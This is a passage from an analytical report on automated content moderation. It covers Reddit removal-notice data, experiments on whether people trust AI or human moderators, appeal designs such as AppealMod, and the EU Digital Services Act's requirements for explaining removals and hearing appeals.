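The Facebook study had no human moderators to compare with the software. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, made that comparison with 11.8 million Reddit removal notices from 2021 to 2025. They sorted the notices by sender: bots, moderators' personal accounts, and shared team accounts that don't show which moderator acted. Then they estimated how likely each user was to follow one of three paths:

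- self-censorship, an unusually steep fall in posting;
- resistance, an unusually high rate of further removals;
- compliance, which is the absence of the other two.

Users were less likely to go quiet after a notice from a bot than after one from a personal account (by 7 percentage points) or a team account (by 8.5 points). They were also more likely to comply after a bot notice, by 4.5 and 7.8 points respectively. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally, and that a team account leaves them feeling there is nobody to appeal to. Both explanations are plausible, but the logs don't record how users felt.

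The bots also handled easier cases. More than half of their notices concerned account problems, such as being too new or having too little karma, Reddit's score for well-received posts. Users with new accounts can become compliant just by waiting two weeks. Only 0.5% of the bots' notices concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with about 4% of those from personal accounts and 7% from team accounts. When Zhou and colleagues compared senders within each type of violation, the gap remained, and it was widest for harmful content. But cases weren't assigned at random, so even within a type, bots may have handled the clear cases and people the more contentious ones.

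Longer explanations were associated with more resistance when the removal concerned harmful content. This seems to conflict with the advice to explain more, but it is one of the weaker results, because most users had no further removals and the differences in resistance were small.

Taken with the two 2019 studies, this suggests that Reddit users don't much mind hearing from a bot, but it would be rash to assume the same of hate-speech classifiers. Being told that you posted hate speech is an accusation, whereas a message that your account is three days too young is easy to check and not insulting. A user whose post is wrongly classified as hate speech will probably want a person to review it. Researchers have tested that preference more directly in experiments with invented posts.

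### Who bears more of the removals

Classifiers make more errors on some groups' posts than on others', so people's experiences of removal should also differ. If a platform relied on a classifier biased against African American English, a user who writes in it and one who doesn't could both follow the rules and still form very different opinions of the platform's moderation, each accurate about their own case.

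Researchers at the University of Michigan, including Samuel Mayworm and Oliver Haimson, surveyed and interviewed marginalised social media users about suspected shadowbanning. Many who believed it had happened to them felt frustrated, had less engagement with their posts and thought worse of the platform, according to the university's *Shadowbanning*. The findings fit earlier research on disproportionate moderation of marginalised users, particularly Black and transgender people. Users' reports cannot establish that a platform suppressed a given post, because engagement falls for many reasons. But tests of classifiers have found bias against some of the same groups, which makes users' suspicions more plausible.

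Removal can be harder on disabled users because a post can take them more effort to write. One respondent to the 2019 Reddit survey, who is autistic, had asked for advice in r/disability. It took her "significant effort" to write in a way that others would receive well, and she was sad that nobody would now read the post or help. Across the whole survey, people who had spent longer on a post were less likely to think its removal was fair.

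Moderation tools can themselves be a barrier. For *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design*, Hosamane, Walters and colleagues (2025) watched 15 blind and low-vision people use the reporting, blocking and filtering tools on Facebook or X, in sessions of two to three hours between November 2024 and April 2025. Participants had to find the controls, get through several screens with a screen reader, and cope with not knowing whether the action had worked. The study concerns protection from other people's posts, which has mattered more since Meta began to rely on user reports for most hateful content in January 2025.

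Hosamane and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind TikTok users struggled to report harassment and some were unfairly sanctioned themselves. In another study they cite, many visually impaired participants did not notice the warning labels that YouTube, Facebook and TikTok had put on misinformation. If a platform designs its removal notices in the same way, some blind users will not learn that their posts have been removed or that they can appeal.

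## Experiments comparing AI and human moderators

Reddit's removal records are weak evidence of whether users prefer bots or human moderators, because the bots handled easier cases. Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment in which they show people a post and a moderation decision, and choose at random whether to say that a human or an AI made the decision. Both groups see the same posts and decisions, so a consistent difference in trust must come from what people think of the moderator.

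In most of these experiments, people trusted AI moderators about as much as human ones on average. Their trust depended on their beliefs about machines, the explanation they received and how clear-cut the post was.

### Average trust in each moderator

In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, the algorithm scored 0.78 points lower than the paid contractors on a legitimacy scale from 5 to 25. Based on the study's standard error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points lower to 0.4 points higher, so with only 93 participants the researchers could not rule out that people see the algorithm as less legitimate.

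The expert panel beat the algorithm more clearly, by 1.81 points. About a quarter of participants suggested that contractors would apply their own beliefs, and 42% expressed some support for the idea that groups are more trustworthy or impartial than a single moderator. People who say they want a human to decide may be picturing something closer to the expert panel, which no platform could convene for millions of removals.

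Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, ran a larger experiment with 676 participants in the United States. They gave participants definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation, then showed each of them one of four posts. Three things varied at random:

- whether an AI, a human or both had classified the post;
- whether the decision was to flag it;
- whether participants saw no further information, a list of words that had counted towards the decision, or the list with an invitation to add words.

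Participants trusted the AI moderator as much as the human one. With about 225 people for each type of moderator, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

Inviting participants to add words raised their trust in the AI, which Molina and Sundar attribute to a greater sense of agency. Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* reports that participants who added terms trusted the AI as much as a human editor. Unitary AI, which sells moderation software, summarizes this research in *Human vs. Machine* and adds that participants also had more trust when a human and an AI decided together.

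Participants answered the trust questions soon after making their suggestions. Users of a real platform would eventually find out whether their suggestions changed anything, and might trust the platform less if they had no effect. A word list is also a poor way to contest a hate-speech decision. The woman who wrote the bus comment would find the slur correctly listed, and she couldn't show that she was quoting someone by adding another word.

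### Two opposing beliefs about machines

Molina and Sundar attribute the similar averages to two mental shortcuts. Their companion paper, *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, defines the "positive machine heuristic" as the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people, and the "negative machine heuristic" as the belief that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgements. Someone may hold both beliefs, and learning that an AI made a decision can bring both to mind.

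The effects can then cancel out. If *a* is how much the AI label strengthens each belief, and *b* is how much each belief changes trust, the part of the label's effect that works through the two beliefs is

effect on trust = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that labeling a moderator as an AI strengthens people's belief that it is accurate by 0.5 points, and each point of that belief raises trust by 0.4. This adds 0.20 to trust. Suppose the label also strengthens the belief that machines miss nuance by 0.6 points, and each point of that belief lowers trust by 0.3. This subtracts 0.18. The net effect is only 0.02, so a researcher who looked only at average trust could wrongly conclude that people don't care whether the moderator is an AI, when in fact the label has two sizable effects on trust that nearly cancel out.

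The evidence that these beliefs cause trust is weaker than the evidence about averages. Molina and Sundar assigned the moderator at random but measured participants' beliefs with a survey, so some participants may have agreed that machines are accurate because they already trusted the system. Penn State reported that trust is lower when users are reminded of what machines cannot judge, but none of the experiment's 18 combinations was designed to remind them of this. A direct test would randomly assign some people to read about the accuracy of machines and others to read about their inability to detect nuance, then compare the two groups' trust.

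The companion study examined who tends to hold each belief. Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* reports that participants who distrusted other people trusted AI moderation more, as did political conservatives. Experienced technology users trusted it less because they doubted that machines could detect nuance. Molina and Sundar suggest that conservatives may distrust mainstream media and social media companies. If so, their greater trust in AI is a little odd, because social media companies choose the AI and set its thresholds.

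The researchers also suggest tailoring what each user sees, such as by stressing accuracy to people who think well of machines and human involvement to people who don't. This could raise trust without making any decision more accurate. Sundar also recommends warning people who trust AI too much about its limits, which would lower misplaced trust. EFF likewise argues that the public should not simply trust platforms to use these systems well. Independent tests partly support the negative belief about machines, since older classifiers often mistook counter-speech for hate and LLMs have done poorly with reclaimed slurs.

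### Explanations and links to the rules

The largest experiment also tested what a platform should tell people about a removal. For *Common sense or censorship* (2021), Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues surveyed 902 people in the United States, 975 in the Netherlands and 993 in Portugal in April 2020. Each participant saw a post containing either profanity or hate speech. The hate speech attacked Mexicans in the United States, Brazilians in Portugal and foreigners in the Netherlands.

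Participants then saw a notice that a moderator had removed the post. The moderator was either a platform employee with a local first name, such as John or Pedro, or an algorithm called ModerHate. Some notices gave no further explanation, some linked to the community guidelines, and others named profanity or hate speech as the reason. Participants rated the decision and the moderator on seven-point scales.

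Gonçalves and colleagues had predicted that people would find the algorithm less trustworthy, less legitimate and less transparent than the human. They found no significant difference in trust or legitimacy, and participants rated the algorithm as more transparent. That advantage existed only when the notice gave no further explanation. The table shows how much higher or lower participants rated the human than the algorithm. The trust and fairness figures come from adding up the study's regression coefficients, with equal weight for profanity and hate speech:

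| Notice | Transparency | Trust | Fairness of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further explanation | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Link to the guidelines | +0.01 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
| Specific reason | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.18 |

All of these differences are smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation. They suggest that people rated the human moderator slightly higher when the notice contained more information, the reverse of what the researchers expected. The evidence is weak because the team estimated 45 coefficients for its experimental conditions, and about two of them would have looked significant by chance even if none of the conditions had any effect.

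When an algorithm removed profanity, linking to the guidelines lowered trust by 0.26 points and the perceived fairness of the outcome by 0.28, compared with giving no explanation. The loss of perceived fairness disappeared when the moderator was human. When an algorithm removed hate speech, the estimated loss of trust was 0.08, but the difference between the two kinds of content was not statistically significant. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that people expect personalised treatment from an algorithm and are disappointed by a general link.

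Giving a specific reason for a removal made it seem more transparent but no fairer. For an algorithm that removed profanity, the transparency rating rose by 0.41 points. In the 2019 Reddit survey, however, people who had received an explanation judged their removals fairer. The results may differ because participants in the experiment had just read an obviously offensive post and hardly needed to be told why it was removed, while many of the Reddit users did not understand what they had done wrong.

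The type of content removed mattered more to participants than whether a human or an algorithm removed it. They rated removing hate speech as fairer than removing profanity by 1.24 points in the United States, 1.13 in the Netherlands and 0.80 in Portugal. They did not think humans were better suited than algorithms to removing hate speech.

Facebook paid for the study through an unrestricted research award and had an obvious interest in the conclusion that platforms can automate moderation without losing users' approval. The researchers state that the company had no part in the design, analysis or reporting. They also registered their hypotheses before collecting data, which left less room to choose a convenient result afterwards.

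In their public report, *How the Public Views Deletion of Offensive Comments*, Masullo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) state that Portuguese participants found deletions by humans fairer and more legitimate than deletions by algorithms. The journal article, however, tested whether effects differed between countries and found no significant difference of this kind. Both results can hold, because a preference can be significant in Portugal and not in the Netherlands even when the gap between the two countries is small enough to be due to chance.

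Wang and Kim (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media*, asked 478 people about removals of hate speech against Muslims or gay people. Participants trusted and accepted the decisions about equally whether a human, an AI or both together had made them. When Wang and Kim added an explanation, participants trusted joint decisions more than decisions by a human alone, which made them more willing to accept the removal. This effect through trust was significant only for hate speech against Muslims.

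That result is easy to overstate, because the study had only about 80 people for each combination of moderator (three kinds) and explanation (given or not), and fewer if they are also divided by target. Wang and Kim also do not report that explanations gave an AI working alone an advantage over a human. In the Gonçalves experiment, a specific reason helped the human more than the algorithm. The two studies give platforms little reason to expect explanations to raise trust in AI in particular.

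### Clear and ambiguous posts

The posts in the Gonçalves experiment were meant to be recognisably offensive. *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022) varied how clear the violation was. For two days, 397 participants used a simulated social network built for the study. Each day they came across a comment with a notice that it had been flagged as harassment. The notice attributed the flag to an automated system, to other users or to no specified source.

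When a comment was clearly harassing, participants had about the same trust in AI, other users and an unnamed source as moderators, according to Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*. When the comment was ambiguous, they were more likely to question the AI's decision and its accountability. The human moderators in this experiment were fellow users, not paid moderators. According to Unitary AI's summary, participants trusted the AI less than other users but about as much as an unnamed source, so the difference could reflect extra trust in fellow users as much as reduced trust in the AI.

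If the pattern also holds for hate speech, people are most suspicious of automated decisions on the kind of post that classifiers often get wrong. A platform could automate clear cases and send ambiguous ones to human moderators. Many platforms already try to do this with score thresholds, but a classifier's score does not measure how ambiguous a post is to a reader, so the system would still remove an ambiguous post with a high score without human review.

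In *Do You Care Who Flagged This Post?*, Bhandari, Ozanne and colleagues found that participants who knew who had moderated one comment were less likely to flag a later harassing comment that nobody had moderated. The researchers suggest that these bystanders thought their help wasn't needed. If the same happens on a real platform, naming moderators could make moderation more open but reduce the user reports it depends on. This would matter at Meta, which now depends more on such reports.

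### Users, an AI and professionals on the same comments

Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared moderation decisions instead of attitudes. The comments came from AOL, which uses OpenWeb's software for its comment sections. OpenWeb's AI, which draws on several signals including Perspective, either publishes a comment and sends it to a professional moderator to check, or holds it for a moderator's approval. The moderator makes the final decision.

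OpenWeb asked 863 registered users whether ten real comments should stay up, which produced 8,588 decisions. The set had two comments each for hate speech, violence, personal attacks, sexual explicitness and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Users saw only the text, not what the AI or the professional moderator had decided.

Users agreed with the AI 64.7% of the time and with the professionals 54.3% of the time. Much of that gap arose because the AI was more lenient. It published seven of the ten comments and the professionals published five, while users wanted to leave comments up in 66.1% of their decisions. A system that published all ten would therefore have agreed with users 66.1% of the time, more often than the AI did. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.19 for the AI and 0.09 for the professionals, where 1 is perfect agreement.

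The AI and the professionals disagreed on just four comments, so the whole difference in agreement comes from those four:

| Comment | AI | Professional | Users who would leave it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doxxing | Publish | Block | 77.7% |
| Sexually explicit | Publish | Block | 66.6% |
| Hate speech, first comment | Publish | Block | 58% |
| Hate speech, second comment | Hold | Publish | 50.3% |

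The two hate-speech comments account for only about 15% of the gap. On those two, users agreed with the AI 54% of the time and with the professionals 46%. The study is less conclusive than its number of user decisions suggests, because asking thousands more people about the same ten comments would not show how they would judge ten others. Barnoy therefore treats the category results as descriptive.

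When users chose to leave a comment up, 38.2% of their reasons were that it was not toxic, and 34.8% were that it was toxic but not enough to justify removal. Another 7.8% appealed to free speech or opposed censorship. Perspective estimates how many people would call a comment toxic, not how many would want it removed. A site that removes comments because they have high toxicity scores will remove more than many of its users want.

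None of this measures trust. Pan and colleagues found that agreement with a decision strongly affects how legitimate people think it is. AOL's users might therefore think better of a more lenient system, whether a person or a machine ran it, though people attacked in the comments might not. The participants were unpaid volunteers. OpenWeb designed and ran the survey with some input from Barnoy, covered modest research expenses and used the collaboration in its own moderation work.

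### Limits of experiments with invented decisions

Almost all participants in these experiments judged the moderation of someone else's post. Participants in the Gonçalves experiment rated the fairness of the outcome at 5.45 out of 7 on average. In the 2019 Reddit survey of people whose own posts had been removed, only 24% thought the removal was fair. The posts and questions differed, but people are more likely to object when the removed post is their own. The finding of similar trust in AI and human moderators therefore applies to people who see others being moderated. Gonçalves and colleagues warn that the effects on people whose own posts are moderated could be stronger or even reversed.

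The AI in the Gonçalves experiment also made no mistakes, because both posts contained what the moderator was supposed to remove. The researchers cite earlier work in which people judged algorithms more harshly than humans after seeing them make mistakes, so the experiment may overstate how much people trust a system they have used for years. Meta estimates that about one in ten removals is an error, so a user who loses several posts has a fair chance of losing at least one by mistake.

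Pan and colleagues provide some evidence that people do not penalize an algorithm more harshly than other moderators for decisions they disagree with. They assigned outcomes at random, so many participants saw decisions they disagreed with, and disagreement lowered the algorithm's score about as much as it lowered the other moderators' scores. But each participant saw the algorithm decide only once. The researchers also chose posts that divided opinion, which gave disagreement more room to affect the scores than posts that nearly everyone wants removed would have.

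A single encounter cannot show how trust grows or declines. The two-day simulation by Ozanne and colleagues is closer to ordinary use, but two days is short compared with the twenty years that Jasmine Ault had her Facebook profile. Participants also had nothing to lose, and it is easy to express trust on a survey when the post belongs to a stranger and the account does not exist. Their answers are better evidence of what people think of AI moderation in general than of whether they would accept an AI's decision to close their own business page.

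The experiments on trust are also dated. The latest, by Wang and Kim, appeared in May 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants who read "AI" in 2020 may have imagined something like a word filter, and Molina and Sundar's system did show them a list of words. People who now use language models every day may be less inclined to think that machines miss nuance, but they may also have seen those models make things up or read about wrongful bans at Meta. The similar ratings from 2020 to 2023 therefore do not show whether people trust an LLM moderator as much as a human one. Barnoy's 2026 data do not show this either, because users did not know what the AI had decided.

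## Experiments on what makes an appeal seem fair

Participants in the trust experiments could rate a removal but not appeal it. Platforms usually do offer an appeal, and many people assume that the offer makes moderation seem fairer. The reasoning has three steps:

1. People care about being heard as well as about winning.
2. An appeal lets them be heard.
3. An appeal therefore makes the system seem fairer, even to people who lose.

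Research on how people deal with courts and the state supports the first step. In work summarised by Pan and colleagues, the psychologist Tom Tyler counts fair procedure and good treatment among the things that make an authority seem legitimate. He also found that many people equate legitimacy with getting the result they wanted, which is a problem for the third step. The moderation industry accepts the second step. TSPA's *User Appeals* lists letting users "have their voices heard" as one purpose of an appeal, alongside correcting mistakes and learning how well users understand the rules.

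An appeal that corrects mistakes is worth having even if it makes no one feel better. But a platform that rejects most appeals and still expects them to build trust relies on the third step.

### Appeals that could not succeed

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment about a suspended account. They compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and asked participants how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision was and how much control they felt. None of the appeal formats improved these ratings.

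The result surprised the researchers, and others have questioned how far it applies. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023), in *AppealMod*, point out that the scenarios were hypothetical and that nothing participants wrote could change the outcome. The fixed outcome makes the experiment less realistic, but it suits the third step, which concerns people who lose their appeals. If some appeals had succeeded, the researchers would have had to separate the effect of being heard from the effect of winning. The hypothetical account is a bigger weakness, because being heard probably matters less to someone imagining a lost account than to someone who has lost twenty years of photographs.

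Participants' written comments suggest why the appeals had so little effect. They contested the suspension, but they also objected to the goal of moderation, to automation and to the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer can restore an account but can't stop the platform from using classifiers or make it treat users consistently, so someone with those complaints could get a careful hearing and still be dissatisfied.

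Participants almost always asked for a human to review the decision, and many did not know what to say or what might persuade a moderator. When the appeal format let them explain themselves, they defended their behaviour, added context and questioned the rules. Vaccaro and her co-authors recommended "scaffolding" appeals, for example with a form that shows users what the reviewer will consider.

Vaccaro's dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems* (2020), contrasts appeals with the settings that let people adjust their news feeds. Those settings made users more satisfied whether or not they worked. The comparison is loose because satisfaction is not the same as perceived fairness. The contrast may arise because users notice a rejected appeal more easily than a setting that does nothing.

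### Contesting the system

An appeal challenges one decision, while contestability is the broader idea that users should be able to influence how a system makes its decisions. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with Facebook's old rule that people must use their real names. The software that enforced it systematically suspended Native Americans with surnames like Brown Eyes and Lone Hill. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, and many others appealed, but the software kept making the same mistake. Facebook changed the process only after the community went to the press.

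To find out what a contestable system might look like, the researchers held nine online design workshops in June 2020. The 33 participants came from groups that have had trouble with moderation: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. One workshop case closely resembled the invented bus comment. Francie Latour was grocery shopping when a man shouted a racist insult at her two young sons. She repeated his words in a Facebook post. Within 20 minutes, when only two friends had replied, Facebook deleted the post with a brief message that it violated the company's standards.

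Participants first graded a platform on the criteria they thought mattered. Twenty of them chose a criterion related to inclusiveness, 19 chose competence and 14 chose communication. Participants then designed their own remedies.

Many participants wanted people like themselves to take part in decisions, through juries of randomly chosen users or an elected board that would settle disputes and help write the rules. They thought such people would understand how a community uses its own words. One man, for example, disliked a word his female relatives call each other, but did not think it was his place to object. Participants also noted that a majority could outvote the minority it was supposed to protect, that the keenest volunteers might be extremists, and that jurors would have to look at disturbing posts.

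Others wanted help making their case and a person to hear it, by phone or video call if necessary. In an exercise that asked for a "magical mug", one participant designed a mug into which users could pour their worries. The worries would evaporate and then fill the mugs at Instagram's next board meeting until the board had to discuss them. Another participant liked this because it reached the people in charge rather than the employees who were "just following the guidelines".

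The most common theme was that participants wanted platforms to show more compassion for the people they moderate, which making appeals faster or more accurate would not achieve by itself.

The workshops were small, and everyone had read about harmful moderation beforehand. They are good evidence of what such users want, but the researchers did not test whether any of the designs would increase trust. The researchers cite an earlier study of an algorithm that distributed goods, in which letting people contest the results improved perceived fairness because people came to see that every possible decision had limits. That may not carry over to moderation. Any division of goods leaves somebody short, but a person whose harmless post was removed can see an obvious solution, which is to restore it. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects’ Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma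 and colleagues also note how little is known about putting contestability into practice.

### Who should hear an appeal

People trusted human and AI moderators about equally when judging initial decisions, but they seem to have a clearer preference about appeals. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision that differed in who did the review, how they did it and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a timely answer, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. One of their reasons was that it offered the best chance of a favourable result, so their preference was partly about the outcome.

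Pan and colleagues compared a wider range of decision-makers, but for initial moderation decisions rather than appeals. Participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries of Facebook users, by 1.68 points on a scale with a 20-point range. The researchers had expected juries to rate highest because they are democratic and independent of the platform. In written comments, 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% that nobody would vet jurors properly. Few participants mentioned independence as a reason for choosing either group. More praised the experts' training, although the survey included very little information about it.

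The survey and the workshops, where juries were a popular idea, may disagree because they considered different kinds of jury. The survey described randomly chosen Facebook users, while many workshop participants had in mind people who knew their own community, and some also wanted jurors to be vetted. A Black user appealing over a reclaimed slur might reasonably trust a jury of other Black users more than a panel of law professors, and trust a random jury less than either.

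Even the experts' advantage was small compared with the effect of agreeing with the decision. Across the five-point agreement scale, the legitimacy score varied by about 7.4 points. Each step towards agreement raised the score by 1.87 points, about as much as replacing the algorithm with experts. An expert decision that someone mildly disagreed with would therefore score about the same as an algorithm's decision that she felt neutral about. A process has to soften the effect of disagreement if losers are to accept it, but the researchers found no sign that experts or juries did so.

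Someone whose own post is at stake probably cares even more about the result, which makes it easy to mistake the effect of winning for the effect of being heard. Suppose that people whose posts are removed rate a platform's fairness at 2.5 out of 7 if they cannot appeal, 2.5 if they appeal and lose, and 5 if they appeal and win. In general,

apparent effect of an appeal = (effect of being heard) + (share who win) × (effect of winning).

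Suppose being heard has no effect on how users rate a platform, but winning an appeal raises their rating by 2.5 points. If half the appeals succeed, people who appeal will rate the platform 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 points higher on average than people who couldn't. The platform could then claim that its appeals process makes users feel fairly treated, although the whole gain came from winning. If only one appeal in ten succeeded, the gain would shrink to 0.25 points. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios avoided this confusion by having every participant lose.

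### A form for banned Reddit users

AppealMod, built by Atreja and colleagues, is one of the few appeal designs that researchers have tested on people with a real stake in the outcome. They developed it with volunteer moderators of r/pics, a picture-sharing community on Reddit with over 29 million members. Before AppealMod, a banned user could appeal with a single sentence, and a moderator might then have to read the user's posting history, ask questions and put up with abuse.

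In AppealMod, a bot answers the appeal with a link to a form. The user copies the reason for her ban, explains the rule in her own words, describes what led to her behaviour and considers whether she would act differently in future. She also picks which of five sample comments the community should allow. Moderators see none of her messages until she submits the form. Afterwards they can talk to her directly, and a moderator always makes the final decision. People who completed the form typically took just under five minutes.

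From April to August 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 880 banned users to the form or to Reddit's usual process, without telling them about the experiment:

| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

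About 70% of the users who got the form gave up. Moderators still granted roughly as many appeals as before, so Atreja and colleagues conclude that the form discouraged mainly insincere and abusive users.

The form clearly protected moderators from abuse. Only about 9% of users whose first message was toxic completed it, compared with 33% of the others. The researchers measured toxicity with Perspective, which often misjudges quotations. For example, it gave a score of 0.8 to a message in which a user repeated his own insult to say that he shouldn't have used it. Such errors should have affected both groups equally.

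It is much less certain that the form did no harm to people with good cases. Moderators granted 11.0% of appeals under the usual process and 9.5% with the form. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the study's counts, runs from about 5.5 percentage points fewer to 2.5 points more. The form could have prevented the reinstatement of half the people who would otherwise have won their appeals, and an experiment of this size might not have detected it.

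Similar totals can also hide a change in who succeeds. A completed form gave moderators useful information, and one said that a user's stated willingness to follow the rules could be enough to lift a ban. Suppose that 15 people who would have won under the usual process gave up when they saw the form, while nine who would have lost won because of what they wrote in it. The total would fall only from 48 to 42.

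Moderators answered 80% of the appeals they saw from users who had completed the form, up from 60% under the usual process. But among everyone who tried to appeal, the share who got an answer from a human fell from 60% to 24%. The researchers did not ask users how fair they thought either process was.

### Bad faith and giving up

Friction, or deliberately added effort, works as a filter only if it deters people with weak cases more than people with strong ones. To test this, Atreja and colleagues trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from a user's first message whether moderators would grant the appeal. Users with better predicted chances were more likely to complete the form. A 10-percentage-point increase in predicted chance was associated with 40% higher odds of completing it.

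However, the model predicts which appeals moderators will grant, not which bans were mistakes. Moderators said they were more likely to reinstate people who apologised and less likely to reinstate those who did not accept that they had done wrong. That makes sense if most banned users did break a rule and the main question is whether they will do it again, but it works poorly for someone who broke no rule. If r/pics banned the woman who wrote the bus comment, she would have to explain a rule she hadn't broken and consider how to behave better next time. She might well give up, or apologise for something she hadn't done. Moderators valued talking to users partly because they sometimes discovered their own mistakes that way, such as when they "simply did not get the joke", but this can't happen if the user gives up before the conversation starts.

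Only about 52 of the 311 people who abandoned their appeals had sent a toxic first message. The rest may have included spammers and people who didn't much care, but also people who struggled to write in English. The researchers collected no demographic data, so they could not check whether the form put off some groups more than others. In the pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form wrote that they did not know why they had been banned, even though the reason was in the message they had received.

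Many users don't appeal even without a form to fill in. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that in West's survey of moderated users, 230 people appealed and 245 chose not to. Some of those who chose not to didn't know how, and others didn't expect an answer, neither of which suggests bad faith. Those who appealed complained of missing instructions, getting no reply, and having no human to deal with.

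Appeals can be harder for users whom platforms already moderate more. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* draws on interviews with people who had lost their accounts, and describes particular difficulties for transgender users and sex workers. Interviewees found appeals opaque and unjust, and described the algorithm as police officer, jury and judge at once. The interviews cannot establish how common such experiences are, but they are a good reason for platforms to find out who drops out of the appeals process before making it any harder.

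The argument for friction is also stronger for volunteers than for companies. At the time of the design work, r/pics had eight unpaid moderators and could not hire more, whereas a large company can decide how many reviewers to employ. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports that 33 practitioners from industry and civil society agreed that good moderation should be transparent and accountable, among other things. Blackwell blames companies' failure to achieve this partly on chronic underinvestment in safety. On that view, a company that adds a form because its queue is too long may be asking users to make up for its decision not to hire enough reviewers.

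### Language models on both sides

AppealMod required written answers because regret is harder to fake in one's own words than by ticking a box. Its experiment ended three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Users can now use a language model to write a thoughtful apology in seconds, so the same form would probably deter fewer insincere people. It might also deter fewer people with poor English, which would be an improvement, but moderators would have a harder time telling the two groups apart.

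Platforms can use the same models to read appeals. The moderators who helped design AppealMod did not want software to decide them. One worried that if a user sincerely asked why a slur was banned, a bot would detect the word and reject the appeal as toxic. Another expected users to learn which answers the system accepted, which would make the answers worthless.

Meta flagged Camille Hanson's business accounts for deletion, then automatically rejected her appeal. Cases like this worry outside groups. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* says that automated systems permanently disable many ordinary users' accounts without a clear explanation or a meaningful chance of human appeal. It accepts that a just process will not be the fastest, and suggests considering temporary restrictions while a permanent penalty is under review.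 The Oversight Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* applies the Board's earlier demands to disabled accounts: users should be able to give written reasons when they appeal, and Meta should disclose any use of AI in the review.

An appeal that accepted written reasons would have let Francie Latour explain that she was quoting the man who insulted her sons. If the platform also disclosed how it reviewed appeals, she would know whether a person had read her explanation. But if users want human reviewers as much as these studies suggest, a platform that admits to using AI may make its appeals seem less fair. In the European Union, platforms cannot leave the decision on an internal appeal to software alone.

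## The European Union's right to reasons and to an appeal

That limit on automated appeals comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's regulation on online platforms. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Before then, platforms explained removals and heard appeals largely by choice, and campaigners tried to persuade them to do both properly.

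### Voluntary principles

In May 2018 a coalition of organisations, advocates and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, a set of minimum standards for platforms that remove posts or suspend accounts. The coalition demanded detailed numbers on moderation, clear notice to affected users, and a robust appeals process. According to the Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation*, notice means telling all users what the platform prohibits and telling each affected user why it removed their post or suspended their account.

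The 2021 version also says that companies should remove content automatically only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. The principles give no figure, so a company that thinks one wrongful removal in ten is acceptable could say it complies.

In July 2026 EFF built on the principles with eight recommendations. It wants companies to use automation to help human moderators, not replace them, and to disclose when and how they use it. EFF also wants them to audit their systems regularly for bias, hold outside vendors to the same standards, and publish assessments of how their moderation affects human rights. Users should be able to appeal and add context, and human moderators should decide those appeals promptly. The other two are for governments, which should not force platforms to automate moderation and should not dictate platforms' design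 choices to favour or disfavour particular expression.

A platform that endorses all of this and then ignores it risks only some bad publicity. Under the DSA, the European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

### One comment under three articles

Suppose the woman who wrote the bus comment lives in Antwerp. A classifier on a large platform scores her comment at 0.995 for hate speech and removes it, although the platform's rules allow people to quote a slur in order to condemn it. Three articles of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, apply to her case.

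Article 14 requires the platform to set out in clear, plain language what it restricts and how it moderates, including its use of algorithms and human review. The largest platforms must publish their terms in the official languages of every member state where they operate, so she can read the exception for quotation in Dutch. The platform must also apply its rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' freedom of expression. If the rules banned all slurs with no exception, her main argument would be that the platform had breached this duty, which is much vaguer than a written exception for quotation.

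In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms rather than to remove content reported as illegal, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The DSA makes it easier for users to hold a platform to its terms, but it seldom helps someone whose lawful comment clearly breaks them.

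Article 17 requires a statement of reasons. Here are two invented notices she might receive:

- "We removed your comment because it goes against our rules on hateful conduct. You can request a review."
- "On 3 March we removed your comment throughout the EU because it contains a slur. Section 4 of our rules bans slurs unless the author is quoting one to condemn it. Our software found and removed the comment, and no person read it first. You can appeal to us free of charge until 3 September, go to an independent dispute body, or go to court."

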